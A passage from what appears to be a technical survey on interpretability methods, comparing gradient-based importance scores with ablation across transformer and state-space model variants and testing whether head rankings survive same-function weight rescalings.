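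A sample can still miss a rare but important component. To guard against this, Kramár and colleagues swap random subsets of the components that AtP\* ranked low. They then compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large an effect the ranking could have missed.

One variant can have smaller logit differences than another everywhere. This might happen after the SoftCap step in the chain of 16 variants, because SoftCap bounds the output scores. Dividing each effect by the difference in $M$ between the two full prompts puts the variants on a common scale, as long as both variants solve the task.

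### Comparing models whose components do not match

Even with perfectly accurate scores, comparing models requires deciding which components to match. Head 3 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because reordering the heads along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, and the same function can end up in different heads in two training runs of the same design. Subtracting the score of head 3 in variant A from that of head 3 in variant B is therefore meaningless.

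**Adding up scores** by layer or type avoids the matching. Because attribution patching is linear, the scores of the heads in one layer add up exactly to the score of that layer's attention output, as Nanda points out. This holds only for signed scores, not absolute ones. For example, head scores of $+3$ and $-3$ add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 6. Scores from different layers don't add up to a joint effect, since part of an early layer's effect passes through the later ones.

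Counts of top-ranked components are less reliable than sums. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of components for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in two Gemma 2 models, but at most 41% of a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B. Much of this contrast may come from the models' different numbers of heads rather than from a difference in how they work. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among only 234 components, so MLP blocks can fill all 23 places in its top 10%. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks among 700 components, so they can fill at most 40% of the 70 places in its top 10%. Even if nearly all MLP blocks ranked near the top in both models, the percentages would differ about this much. Comparing the average score of an MLP block with that of a head in each model would avoid this artefact.

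**Matching by function** means finding components that do the same job. For the two-name task, a researcher could search each model for heads that attend from the last word to the correct name and raise that name's logit, then compare those heads' scores. Gradient scores alone cannot match heads by function. *Entropy Meets Importance* notes that heads with very different attention patterns can have similar importance scores if their outputs are comparable.

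*Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) computes the mask gradient separately for each task to find heads that specialize. Scores from several tasks could form a profile of each head, but Li and Subramani's results suggest that such profiles would often be too similar to match components reliably. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, including one attention sink.

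Single neurons gave much more specific circuits, with a difference of 29.4 points under EAP-IG. But the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Because the neurons vary so much between examples, they too are hard to match.

Heads do not always match one-to-one between models. A function performed by one head in one model may be split between two heads in another, and one head may perform several functions. Nanda mentions a head in a four-layer model that continues repeated text in one part of a task and attends to the previous token in another. A test of only one of these behaviours would match it to the wrong kind of head. Researchers should first try the matching on two models of the same variant trained with different seeds. If it fails there, a failure between variants is little evidence about the design.

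**Comparing distributions** measures how the scores are spread, regardless of which component has which score. For example, six heads in variant A might have scores of 4, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, while all six in variant B have a score of 1. Both sets add up to 6, but the highest-scoring head accounts for 67% of the total in A and each head accounts for 17% in B. Applying the effective-rank formula to the scores gives 2.4 effective heads in A and 6 in B.

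Li and Subramani plot the share of each circuit that lies at or below a given fraction of the model's layers, so that models with 26 and 36 layers can be compared. Most circuit components were in later layers, but EAP-IG selected more early components than RelP did, so comparisons of depth also have to use the same estimator throughout.

Baroni and colleagues similarly compared a functional property by counting the heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token. These made up 55.3% of heads in the original model and 45.3% in the version without LayerNorm. Counting heads this way lets us compare how common attention sinks are in the two models without matching individual heads between them.

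Noise and the number of heads can both distort comparisons of how scores are distributed across heads. Random estimation errors give small scores to heads that do nothing, so a variant with noisier scores appears to spread its work over more heads. If a variant replaces six heads with twelve narrower ones and each pair divides one old head's work equally, the effective number of heads doubles, although the layer's total contribution is the same. Dividing the effective number by the actual number of heads corrects for this, and the layer totals show whether attention as a whole has changed.

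## Testing gradient scores against ablation

Comparing the gradient scores of two variants makes sense only if high scores mark the components that a model depends on, and do so about equally well in both variants. To test this, a researcher can check whether ranking components by gradient score matches ranking them by the damage that ablating them causes. How well the two rankings match depends on the task, the number of components removed at once, and apparently the architecture.

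### Hidden heroes and gradient bloats

Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each model has four layers, with four heads and one MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models on lists of 3 to 7 numbers and tested them on lists of 8 to 11, counting an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. The gradient score was the norm adjusted for parameter count, using $W_V$ for each head and $W_{\text{out}}$ for each MLP. The ablation score was the drop in test accuracy after replacing a component's output with its mean or with zeros.

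| Task | Seeds | Rank correlation, mean ablation | Rank correlation, zero ablation | Range over seeds, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.24 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

The difference between the tasks is clear, but the results for single seeds are weaker evidence. Rank correlations between random orderings of 20 items have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} \approx 0.23$, about as large as the spread between the sorting seeds. Ye describes the gradient as inversely predictive in the seed with a correlation of −0.18, but a random ordering would score that low about one time in five.

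Ye calls a component a *gradient bloat* if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a *hidden hero* if it ranks at least six places lower. This threshold is lenient, since about half of 20 items would differ by six or more places between two random rankings.

The pattern across layers is more convincing. In the ten sorting models, 21 of the 40 second-layer heads were bloats and only one was a hero. In the last layer, 17 of 40 were heroes and none were bloats. Ye also reports that particular heads keep their roles across seeds, such as one last-layer head that was a hero in seven of the ten models. But head numbers are arbitrary, so this consistency probably reflects the layer and chance.

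Part of the mismatch may come from depth alone. On sorting, the mean gradient norm of the heads was 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from the first layer to the last. The residual Jacobian product can make gradients vary with depth like this, whatever the heads compute. Ranking heads only within each layer, and pooling the results over seeds, would show how much of the mismatch remains.

### When the bloats matter more

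Ye then removed the two most extreme components of each kind together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Removed | Reversal | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden heroes | −36.4 ± 22.8 | −13.9 ± 9.4 |
| Two gradient bloats | −10.1 ± 10.4 | −25.4 ± 23.2 |

On sorting, removing the bloats reduced accuracy more on average than removing the heroes, although the results vary widely between seeds. In the abstract, Ye reports a large drop in accuracy from removing the heroes, but that result comes from reversal, where gradients and ablation mostly agree.

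Removing the sorting bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio divides the joint drop by the average drop from one removal. If the effects were additive, the joint drop would equal the sum of the individual drops. The sorting models had 3.5 bloat heads each on average, so if those were the components removed, the sum would be about 11 points, and the measured joint drop would be about four times as large.

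The joint damage also ranged from 10 to 73 points. In two models it reduced accuracy to zero. In another, the joint damage was 14 points and the average single effect was 9, so the joint damage was smaller than the sum of even two average single effects. Joint effects larger than the sum of the single effects are therefore common in these models but not universal.

### Does redundancy explain the gap?

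Ye proposes that bloats form a redundant circuit. Each one receives a strong gradient, but the others compensate when it is removed. This fits the ablation results, but redundant parts often have small gradients.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example that shows why. A one-variable network computes $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ increases from 0, the output rises to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two heads' outputs, each equal to 1. Then $x = 2$, where the gradient is zero. Removing one head leaves the output at 1, but removing both drops it to 0. A gradient ranking would therefore put these heads at the bottom, even though the network needs at least one of them, as with Ye's bloats.

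Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, reach the same conclusion for groups of components in which any one member is enough. Gradient-based estimates that start from the intact model miss all the connections in such a group. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, prove that the gradients of attention scores nearly vanish in the redundant-attention cases that motivated GIM. This proof applies less directly to Ye's experiment, because it concerns the gradients that reach queries and keys. Ye measured $W_V$, and the value vectors still receive gradients in such cases.

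Another kind of redundancy would also produce Ye's pattern. Suppose the correct number leads its nearest rival by 3 logits, and each of two heads contributes 2 logits to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, but removing both turns the lead into −1. The heads' effects on the logits add up, and neither head compensates for the other. The joint effect looks surprising only because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the lead. In this case both heads have nonzero gradients, since the lead responds to each.

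*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this kind of pattern in models that process images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads flipped many predictions, and in 85.5% of those cases no single head could flip the prediction. Removing single heads still reduced the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7. In PaliGemma 3B, that share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Comparing the models by ablating single heads would therefore make Qwen-VL look much less dependent on these heads than it is.

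The two scores may also disagree because they depend on different lists. Ye's sorting models got 22% to 36% of the test lists wrong. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, so a token predicted with probability 0.1 produces an error signal 90 times as large as one predicted with probability 0.99. The gradient may therefore come mostly from lists the model gets wrong, while ablation can lower accuracy only on lists it gets right. Computing the gradient on correctly sorted lists alone and measuring ablation damage by loss would test this explanation.

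Attention sinks are another possible explanation. They can inflate the gradient of $W_V$, and Ye's example plots show bloat heads with diffuse attention or attention to sink tokens. Ye presents the redundancy account as a hypothesis, and the experiment does not rule out these alternatives.

### Backup heads

Single ablation can miss important components too, so it is an imperfect standard for judging gradients. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on prompts with two names, where three heads normally write the correct name. Removing all three lowers the logit margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The damage is measured in logits, so the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy cannot explain this result.

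Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Their solution is to measure each head $u$ twice, before and after removing a chosen set $S$:

$$C_u(S) = D(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - D(u \mid \text{model intact})$$

Here $D$ is how much the model's output changes when the researcher removes $u$. In the two-head example, $D$ rises from 0 to 1 after the other head is removed, so the score is 1. An irrelevant head would score 0.

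They tested how well several scores separate the eight backup heads from the other 133. They measured this with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 |
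| Gradient score, after removing the three main heads | 0.767 |
| Change in AtP\* score after removing them | 0.938 |
| Change in ablation effect, $C_u(S)$ | 0.941 |

Gradients can therefore find backups almost as well as ablation if the researcher compares the gradients before and after removing $S$. The choice of $S$ matters, since removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUC of only 0.40.

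Joint removal does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. These terms can be positive or negative. On the two-name task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7. Evidently, some of the remaining heads reduce the logit difference once the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

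### What replaces the missing output

A head's output is the sum of its average and a part that varies with the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. A head that adds nearly the same vector every time may look essential under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model needs the constant vector but not the computation behind it. If one variant has many more such heads than the other, the choice of ablation method can determine which variant appears to depend more on attention.

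How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on which components the researcher removes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the components its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, and replacing them with zeros, means or outputs from other inputs gave results within seven percentage points of one another. When it instead kept those components and replaced everything else, zeros preserved 33% of predictions, but outputs from other inputs preserved only 3%. Using zeros also deletes components that push against the prediction, which can make the kept components look better than they are.

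Rankings can vary less than effect sizes across ablation methods. On factual recall in GPT-2 Small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP ranked highest under three kinds of replacement, although the effect sizes differed. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared head rankings from the two directions of activation patching and found rank correlations ranging from 0.996 on a task with nearly identical prompt pairs to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task where the model has to complete a year. When two reference rankings correlate at only 0.10, no gradient ranking can agree closely with both. A low correlation between gradients and ablation therefore means little until the researcher knows how well two forms of ablation agree.

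### Necessity and Plasticity

Ye's models all share one design. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with Mamba-style *state-space models*, which carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. The paper distinguishes two properties of a layer.

*Necessity* is the rise in loss when the model skips layer $\ell$. *Plasticity* is the size of the weight change $\Delta W_\ell$ when the model learns a new task:

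$$N_\ell = L(\text{model without } \ell) - L(\text{model}), \qquad P_\ell = \lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert_F$$

For most experiments, they fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. They then computed the rank correlation between Necessity and Plasticity across the layers of each model and averaged it over ten tasks.

| Family | Correlation by model size |
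|---|---|
| Qwen3, transformer | 0.6B: −0.25; 1.7B: −0.47; 4B: −0.23; 8B: −0.30; 14B: −0.06; 32B: +0.07 |
| Llama 3, transformer | 1B: −0.74; 3B: −0.48; 8B: −0.62; 70B: +0.01 |
| Mamba | 130M: +0.22; 370M: +0.22; 790M: +0.25; 2.8B: +0.28 |
| RWKV, another recurrent design | 3B: +0.54 |
| Falcon-Mamba | 7B: −0.02 |
| Zamba2, hybrid of Mamba and attention | 2.7B: +0.05 |

In the smaller transformers, the early layers are the most necessary and the late layers change most during fine-tuning, so necessity and change are negatively correlated. In Mamba, the middle layers change most and the layers near both ends are the most necessary, but the two profiles overlap enough to give a positive correlation. The correlation is near zero in the two largest transformers, partly because their early layers change more than those of the smaller ones. It is already close to zero in the 14-billion-parameter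 Qwen3, so the negative correlation is reliable only up to about 8 billion parameters.

Abbes and colleagues checked several other explanations. The first layer accounts for 62% of total Necessity in the average transformer, against 19% in Mamba. Excluding that layer changed the average correlation only from −0.39 to −0.35 in transformers of up to 14 billion parameters. This control is weaker than it appears, because a single layer has limited influence on a rank correlation, however large its score. Full fine-tuning without LoRA is a stronger check, and the correlation had the same sign in all 13 models they retrained.

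Results were less consistent when both properties were measured within attention alone or within MLPs alone. The correlations stayed negative in Llama 8B, at −0.58 and −0.27, but were −0.07 and +0.15 in Qwen3 8B. The negative correlation for whole layers in Qwen3 8B may therefore come partly from combining different parts of a block.

The models are public checkpoints that differ in training data and loss as well as architecture. Size is another confounder, since all four Mamba models have under 3 billion parameters and the one larger state-space model, Falcon-Mamba, has a value near zero. But the two architectures still differ strongly at about 3 billion parameters, where Llama's value is −0.48 and Mamba's is +0.28.

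Zamba2's attention and Mamba blocks train together on the same data, so comparing them avoids differences in training between models. Nine of its 54 blocks (16.7%) contain attention, and they account for 36.3% of the total LoRA update but only 10.4% of total Necessity. So attention blocks can be plastic without being especially necessary. However, the attention blocks share weights, and a shared matrix collects gradients from every place the model uses it, which could enlarge its updates. Abbes and colleagues interpret Zamba2's near-zero correlation as the average of a transformer-like part and a Mamba-like part. Testing this interpretation would require a separate correlation for each type of block.

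### Why the families might differ

Abbes and colleagues suggest that a transformer's first layer has a special role because all later layers build on its output, while the late layers are close to the loss and easy to adapt. They argue that Mamba lacks this asymmetry because every layer reads the current token. This explanation is doubtful because later Mamba blocks read the residual stream, as later transformer blocks do.

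Their theorem for transformers is also too weak to explain the measurements. It guarantees that the early half of the network holds at least a share

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n(1+\beta)^n}$$

of total Necessity, where $n$ is the number of layers, $\kappa$ compares the size of the first layer's output with the others', and $\beta$ limits the norm of each layer's Jacobian. With $n = 32$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed share is about 1.5%. In the 32-layer Llama, the first layer alone holds 54%.

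Abbes and colleagues also misreport older work in arguing that importance scores inevitably disagree. They state that Sundararajan and colleagues proved three requirements incompatible, but the 2017 paper shows that integrated gradients satisfy all three. *Sensitivity* requires a nonzero score for an input if changing that input alone changes the output. *Implementation invariance* requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the total change in output. Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the flat part of the ReLU example shows. The error does not affect the measurements of Abbes and colleagues, but it removes one of their arguments for expecting disagreement.

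### What gradient and Fisher scores mean in each family

Abbes and colleagues also compared other scores with Necessity and Plasticity. Their gradient score is the average norm of a layer's weight gradient. The *Fisher score* averages the squared norm instead:

$$F_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert \nabla_{W_\ell} L(x) \rVert^2$$

Researchers use it as a rough estimate of curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

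| Score | Family | Correlation with Necessity | Correlation with Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Transformers | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Gradient | Mamba | Positive | Positive |
| Fisher | Transformers | Positive | Negative |
| Fisher | Mamba | Positive | Zero or positive |

A high gradient score thus marks a layer whose removal hurts performance substantially in both families. During fine-tuning, however, such a layer changes little in transformers and more in Mamba. A team that used gradient scores to decide where to fine-tune would choose the wrong layers in one of the two designs. The evidence for Mamba is thin, because Abbes and colleagues ran the gradient score on only the smallest of the four Mamba models, and their Fisher comparison covers two models from each family.

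High curvature can explain why a layer with a large gradient has a small update. Suppose one weight in each of two layers equals 1. In layer A the gradient is 1 and the curvature is 10, while in layer B the gradient is 0.5 and the curvature is 1. For a quadratic loss, the size of the best change in a weight is the gradient divided by the curvature, which is 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by half the curvature minus the gradient, which is 4 in A and 0 in B. Layer A therefore has the larger gradient and the higher Necessity, but the lower Plasticity. If both layers had a curvature of 5, the updates would be 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, and the layer with the larger gradient would also have the higher Plasticity. The relation between gradients and updates thus depends on how curvature varies with depth, which can change with the architecture.

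The positive correlation with Necessity seems to conflict with Ye, who found large gradients in early heads that had little effect when removed individually. But skipping a layer removes all its heads and its MLP together. Removing Ye's bloats together, most of them in the second layer, also hurt performance substantially. Gradients may therefore track the importance of a whole early layer better than that of its individual heads. Removing whole layers from Ye's models would test this.

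Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then another, updating either the most or the least plastic layers. They measured forgetting as the factor by which perplexity on the first task rose. In transformers, it averaged 3.24 for the most plastic layers and 2.33 for the least plastic ones. In state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, but updating the most plastic layers caused more forgetting in the 370-million-parameter Mamba and less in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Plasticity therefore seems to be a poorer guide to forgetting in Mamba than in transformers, though the choice of layers may still matter.

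### A validation procedure

To compare two variants by gradient score, a researcher can first validate the score in each variant separately:

1. **Train several seeds.** Five per variant is a reasonable minimum. Use checkpoints at matched loss, and compute gradients and ablation effects on the same held-out text.
2. **Remove each component alone,** once with zeros and once with its mean output. Record the change in loss as well as accuracy, because loss also registers damage that does not flip an answer.
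3. **Compute the rank correlation** between gradient and ablation for each seed and each replacement. Keep heads and MLPs apart, since a pooled correlation can be high merely because every MLP outranks every head. Also correlate the two ablation rankings with each other, to see how much agreement is realistic.
4. **Remove groups jointly.** Compare the ten heads with the highest gradient scores, the ten with the lowest, and several random groups with the same number of heads from each layer. Divide each group's joint damage by the sum of its single effects. A ratio well above 1 means that single ablation understates the group's importance.
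5. **Recompute the gradients after a removal.** Components whose scores rise sharply are candidate backups, which further ablation can confirm.

For the 12-layer baseline, the single ablations take 84 × 2 = 168 evaluations per trained model, or 1,680 for two variants with five seeds each. Training the ten models takes far more compute.

Researchers should report the correlations separately for each variant. Suppose they average 0.70 in variant A and 0.35 in variant B, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10 over five seeds. The pooled average of about 0.53 would suggest that the score is moderately reliable, although it works well in A and poorly in B. Researchers should then compare the variants by ablation and use gradients only within A. If the correlations were similar, researchers could compare how the rankings are distributed over layers, but not the raw size of the scores, because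 a rank correlation does not depend on scale.

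## Testing whether a score depends on how the weights are written

A gradient score can agree with ablation in both variants and still depend on an arbitrary choice of how the weights are written, because many different sets of weights compute the same function but have different gradients. A *same-function rewriting* changes a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. If such a rewriting changes a score, the score does not depend on the function alone, and a difference between two variants may only reflect how their weights are written.

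### Rescaling a head

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves it unchanged. For any positive number $c$, a researcher can therefore replace a head's weights by

$$W_Q' = c\,W_Q, \qquad W_K' = \tfrac{1}{c}\,W_K$$

and the head attends exactly as before. The old query weights are $W_Q'/c$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla_{W_Q'} L = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla_{W_Q} L, \qquad \nabla_{W_K'} L = c\,\nabla_{W_K} L$$

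Suppose a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, both inputs are 1, and the loss changes by 0.5 per unit of attention score. The attention score is 6, and the gradients are $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for the query weight and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for the key weight. Multiplying the query weight by $c = 4$ and dividing the key weight by $c$ changes the weights to 8 and 0.75. The attention score is still 6, but the gradients are now 0.375 and 4.

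The value and output weights can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying $W_V$ by $c$ and dividing the head's slice of $W_O$ by $c$ doesn't change the vector the head adds to the residual stream. For example, suppose a head gathers the value 5 and multiplies it by an output weight of 0.2, and the error signal at the output is 0.3. The output is 1, and the output weight's gradient is $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. With $c = 4$, the head gathers 20 and multiplies it by 0.05, so the output is still 1, but the gradient is $20 \times 0.3 = 6$.

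In an ordinary attention head, any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $T$ can replace the number $c$, since $W_V T$ and $T^{-1} W_O$ have the same product as $W_V$ and $W_O$. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on the weights, the only other way to rewrite standard attention without changing its function is to reorder the heads. The paper counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. The 12-layer baseline, with 72 heads in total and 128 dimensions per head, has $72 \times 2 \times 128^2$, or about 2.4 million.

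### Any ranking of heads is possible

Kim proved how far rescaling can distort a ranking. Give each head a score equal to the joint norm of its two gradients, for instance those of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If the squared norms are $a$ and $b$ before rescaling, the score afterwards is

$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c^2} + b\,c^2}$$

The joint score's smallest possible value is $\sqrt{2\sqrt{ab}}$, and it has no upper limit. The query and key weights above have a joint score of 1.80. Rescaling can lower it no lower than 1.73, but $c = 4$ raises it to 4.02, and larger scales raise it further.

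The theorem states that for any ordering of the heads there are scales that produce it, while the function stays the same. It requires four conditions:

- The loss is differentiable.
- There are at least two heads.
- Each head can take any positive scale independently of the others without changing the function.
- Both gradients of every head are nonzero.

To prove this, we choose a number larger than every head's minimum score, assign the heads target scores above that number in the desired order, and solve for each head's $c$. Any three heads can therefore be made the top three. For queries and keys, the last condition excludes heads that attend to only one token, because their gradients are zero and stay zero at any scale.

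Kim carried out this construction on one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads without changing any prediction. Scores based on one matrix are even easier to distort. Ye's head score uses only $W_V$, so rescaling can make it arbitrarily small or large, and dividing by the parameter count does not prevent this.

Other measurements, including *sharpness*, have the same weakness. Sharpness measures how quickly the loss rises around the trained weights, and researchers have used it to predict how well a network generalizes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because attention allows so many ways to rewrite the weights without changing the function.

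### What the audits found

Kim calls the practical test *Gradient Reliability under Reparameterization*, or GRR. It rewrites a trained model, checks that the predictions are the same, and then compares the gradient scores and the decisions based on them.

The main set contains 66 tests of single attention layers in public text classifiers. In each test, Kim rescaled the layer's 12 heads by different factors between 0.125 and 10 and ranked the heads by raw gradient norm before and after rescaling. The median overlap between the top three heads in the two rankings was 1/3 (one head), the same as for two random choices of three heads from twelve. In a larger set of DistilBERT tests with the same range of scales, the mean overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.25 for random choices.

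Kim tested an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy. Kim made a second version by rescaling the queries and keys in every layer, and the two versions made identical predictions on the test examples. Kim then ranked all 144 heads in each version by gradient and removed the 22 lowest. After pruning, the original model's accuracy was 50.92% and the rescaled model's was 94.84%.

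The two sets of removed heads had 18 heads in common. Pruning by the ranking from the original published weights removed every head in the final layer, while pruning by the ranking from the rewritten weights kept two of them. Losing the whole layer's attention probably explains the collapse, though Kim did not restore those two heads separately to check. The rewritten weights gave the better result even though they were deliberately distorted, so the example is evidence that the ranking is unstable, not that rewriting makes rankings worse.

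This was the largest gap in 14 tests that pruned or ranked heads across a whole model. When Kim removed only the three lowest-ranked heads of a single layer, the largest difference in accuracy was 1.47 percentage points.

### How unequal real weights are

A factor of 10 is a severe test because ordinary training does not seem to produce anything close to it. In eight public checkpoints, Kim compared the norms of the two matrices in each query–key and value–output pair. The larger norm was at most 1.19 times the smaller for queries and keys, and at most 1.43 times for values and outputs. Making the norms equal in every pair would take scales between 0.837 and 1.077. If both extremes occurred in one model, the choice of scale would change the ratio between two heads' gradients by a factor of about 1.29.

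There is a reason to expect mild imbalance. Since the loss is the same for every $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero, which gives

$$\langle W_Q, \nabla_{W_Q} L \rangle = \langle W_K, \nabla_{W_K} L \rangle$$

Under gradient descent with very small steps, $\lVert W_Q \rVert^2 - \lVert W_K \rVert^2$ never changes, so pairs whose norms start nearly equal stay that way. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves more generally that a gradient is perpendicular to every direction along which the function stays the same. In a small attention model, the share of the gradient along such directions was about $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random matrices. Adam and Muon do not follow the gradient exactly, so they can change this difference. But when Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT with AdamW for three epochs, the summary figures for imbalance stayed the same to three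 decimals.

These checkpoints are all text encoders or image classifiers. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for the 16-variant chain, most of which uses Muon. A variant that starts with a much smaller $W_O$ than its reference could also keep that difference through training. Some software rewrites weights on purpose. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the values inside each head to make a model easier to store at low precision, and Kim lists older methods that move scale from one matrix to another. A researcher who compares downloaded checkpoints may not know which ones were rewritten this way.

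Kim also tested a milder range of scales, from 0.5 to 2. In DistilBERT, the mean top-three overlap was 0.79 and the rank correlation was 0.84. In BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the mean overlap ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. The next table shows the results when Kim applied these milder scales to values and outputs throughout a model and removed the 15% of heads with the lowest or highest gradients. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

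| Model and task | Lowest 15%: overlap | Gap between pruned models | Highest 15%: overlap | Gap between pruned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.833 | 0.46 points | 0.375 | 0.57 points |
| RoBERTa, question answering (QNLI) | 0.760 | 0.40 points | 0.419 | 18.47 points |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.630 | 17.89 points | 0.333 | 7.35 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 images | 0.913 | 0.24 points | 0.517 | 4.35 points |
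| GPT-2 Medium, Wikipedia text | 0.634 | 0.84 perplexity | 0.487 | 8.68 perplexity |
| GPT-2 Large, Wikipedia text | 0.565 | 0.04 perplexity | 0.367 | 18.27 perplexity |

The overlaps are well above chance (about 0.08 for 22 heads out of 144), but low enough to change which heads a researcher would call important. The gap in accuracy does not reliably show how much the sets of heads differ. On film reviews, two largely different sets of top heads led to almost the same accuracy. On paraphrases, stronger scales lowered the overlap for the top heads from 0.333 to 0.158, yet the gap shrank from 7.35 points to 1.47.

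Kim argues that a ranking that fails under the mild range can also fail from the imbalance already present in ordinary checkpoints, but the measurements don't quite support this. A scale of 2 makes one matrix's norm four times the other's if they start out equal, far beyond the largest ratio of 1.43 in the public checkpoints. A direct test would compare each checkpoint's ranking before and after balancing, and one of Kim's experiments comes close. Kim removed the highest-ranked heads of a RoBERTa model in four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time. Accuracy fell to 68.63% with both the published and the balanced weights, but only to 82.11% with strongly rescaled ones. The natural imbalance seems to have made little difference, at least in that model.

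### The effect on $W_O$ spectra

Liu and colleagues do not test whether their gradient spectra stay the same when the weights are rewritten, and Kim does not study spectra, but the answer follows from combining their papers.

Each row of the gradient table $G$ holds one text's gradient for $W_O$, which splits into one block per head. If head $h$ has its values multiplied by $c_h$ and its slice of $W_O$ divided by $c_h$, its block of $G$ is multiplied by $c_h$. Let $G_h$ be the part of the table that belongs to head $h$. The matrix of inner products then becomes

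$$K' = \sum_h c_h^2\, G_h G_h^{\top}$$

If all heads share one scale, $K'$ is a multiple of $K$. Every singular value changes by the same factor, so the normalized spectrum, the effective rank and the power-law slope stay the same. Scaling heads differently gives some more weight than others, which changes the shape of the spectrum.

Suppose the gradients for two texts each have length 1, with the first entirely in head 1 and the second entirely in head 2. Both singular values are 1, and the effective rank is 2.00. If head 1 has a scale of 2 and head 2 a scale of 1/2, the singular values become 2 and 0.5. The effective rank falls to 1.25 when computed from the squared singular values, or 1.65 from the singular values themselves. A researcher would conclude that the gradients had become more concentrated, although the model still computes the same function.

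The distortion is much smaller at the imbalance found in the public checkpoints. Scales that differ by a factor of 1.29 lower the effective rank in this example only to 1.94. So it is unlikely to explain a large difference between two variants trained from similar starting weights, but it could matter for small differences late in the chain.

If $T$ is a rotation, it turns every text's gradient within a head in the same way and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so $K$ stays the same. A rotation like the one in *GaugeQuant* therefore cannot affect this spectrum or the gradient norm of $W_O$. These can change only if the rewriting stretches some directions more than others.

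A simple correction is to multiply each head's block by the norm of that head's slice of $W_O$. Rescaling changes the block and the norm by reciprocal factors, so their product stays the same. The corrected spectrum describes how the loss responds to equal percentage changes in each head's weights. Computing it requires no new gradients if the researcher stores the six matrices $G_h G_h^{\top}$ separately, which takes about six megabytes for 512 texts.

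### Which rewritings survive in each design

Before comparing two variants, a researcher has to know which rewritings each of them allows, because a design change can add or remove some.

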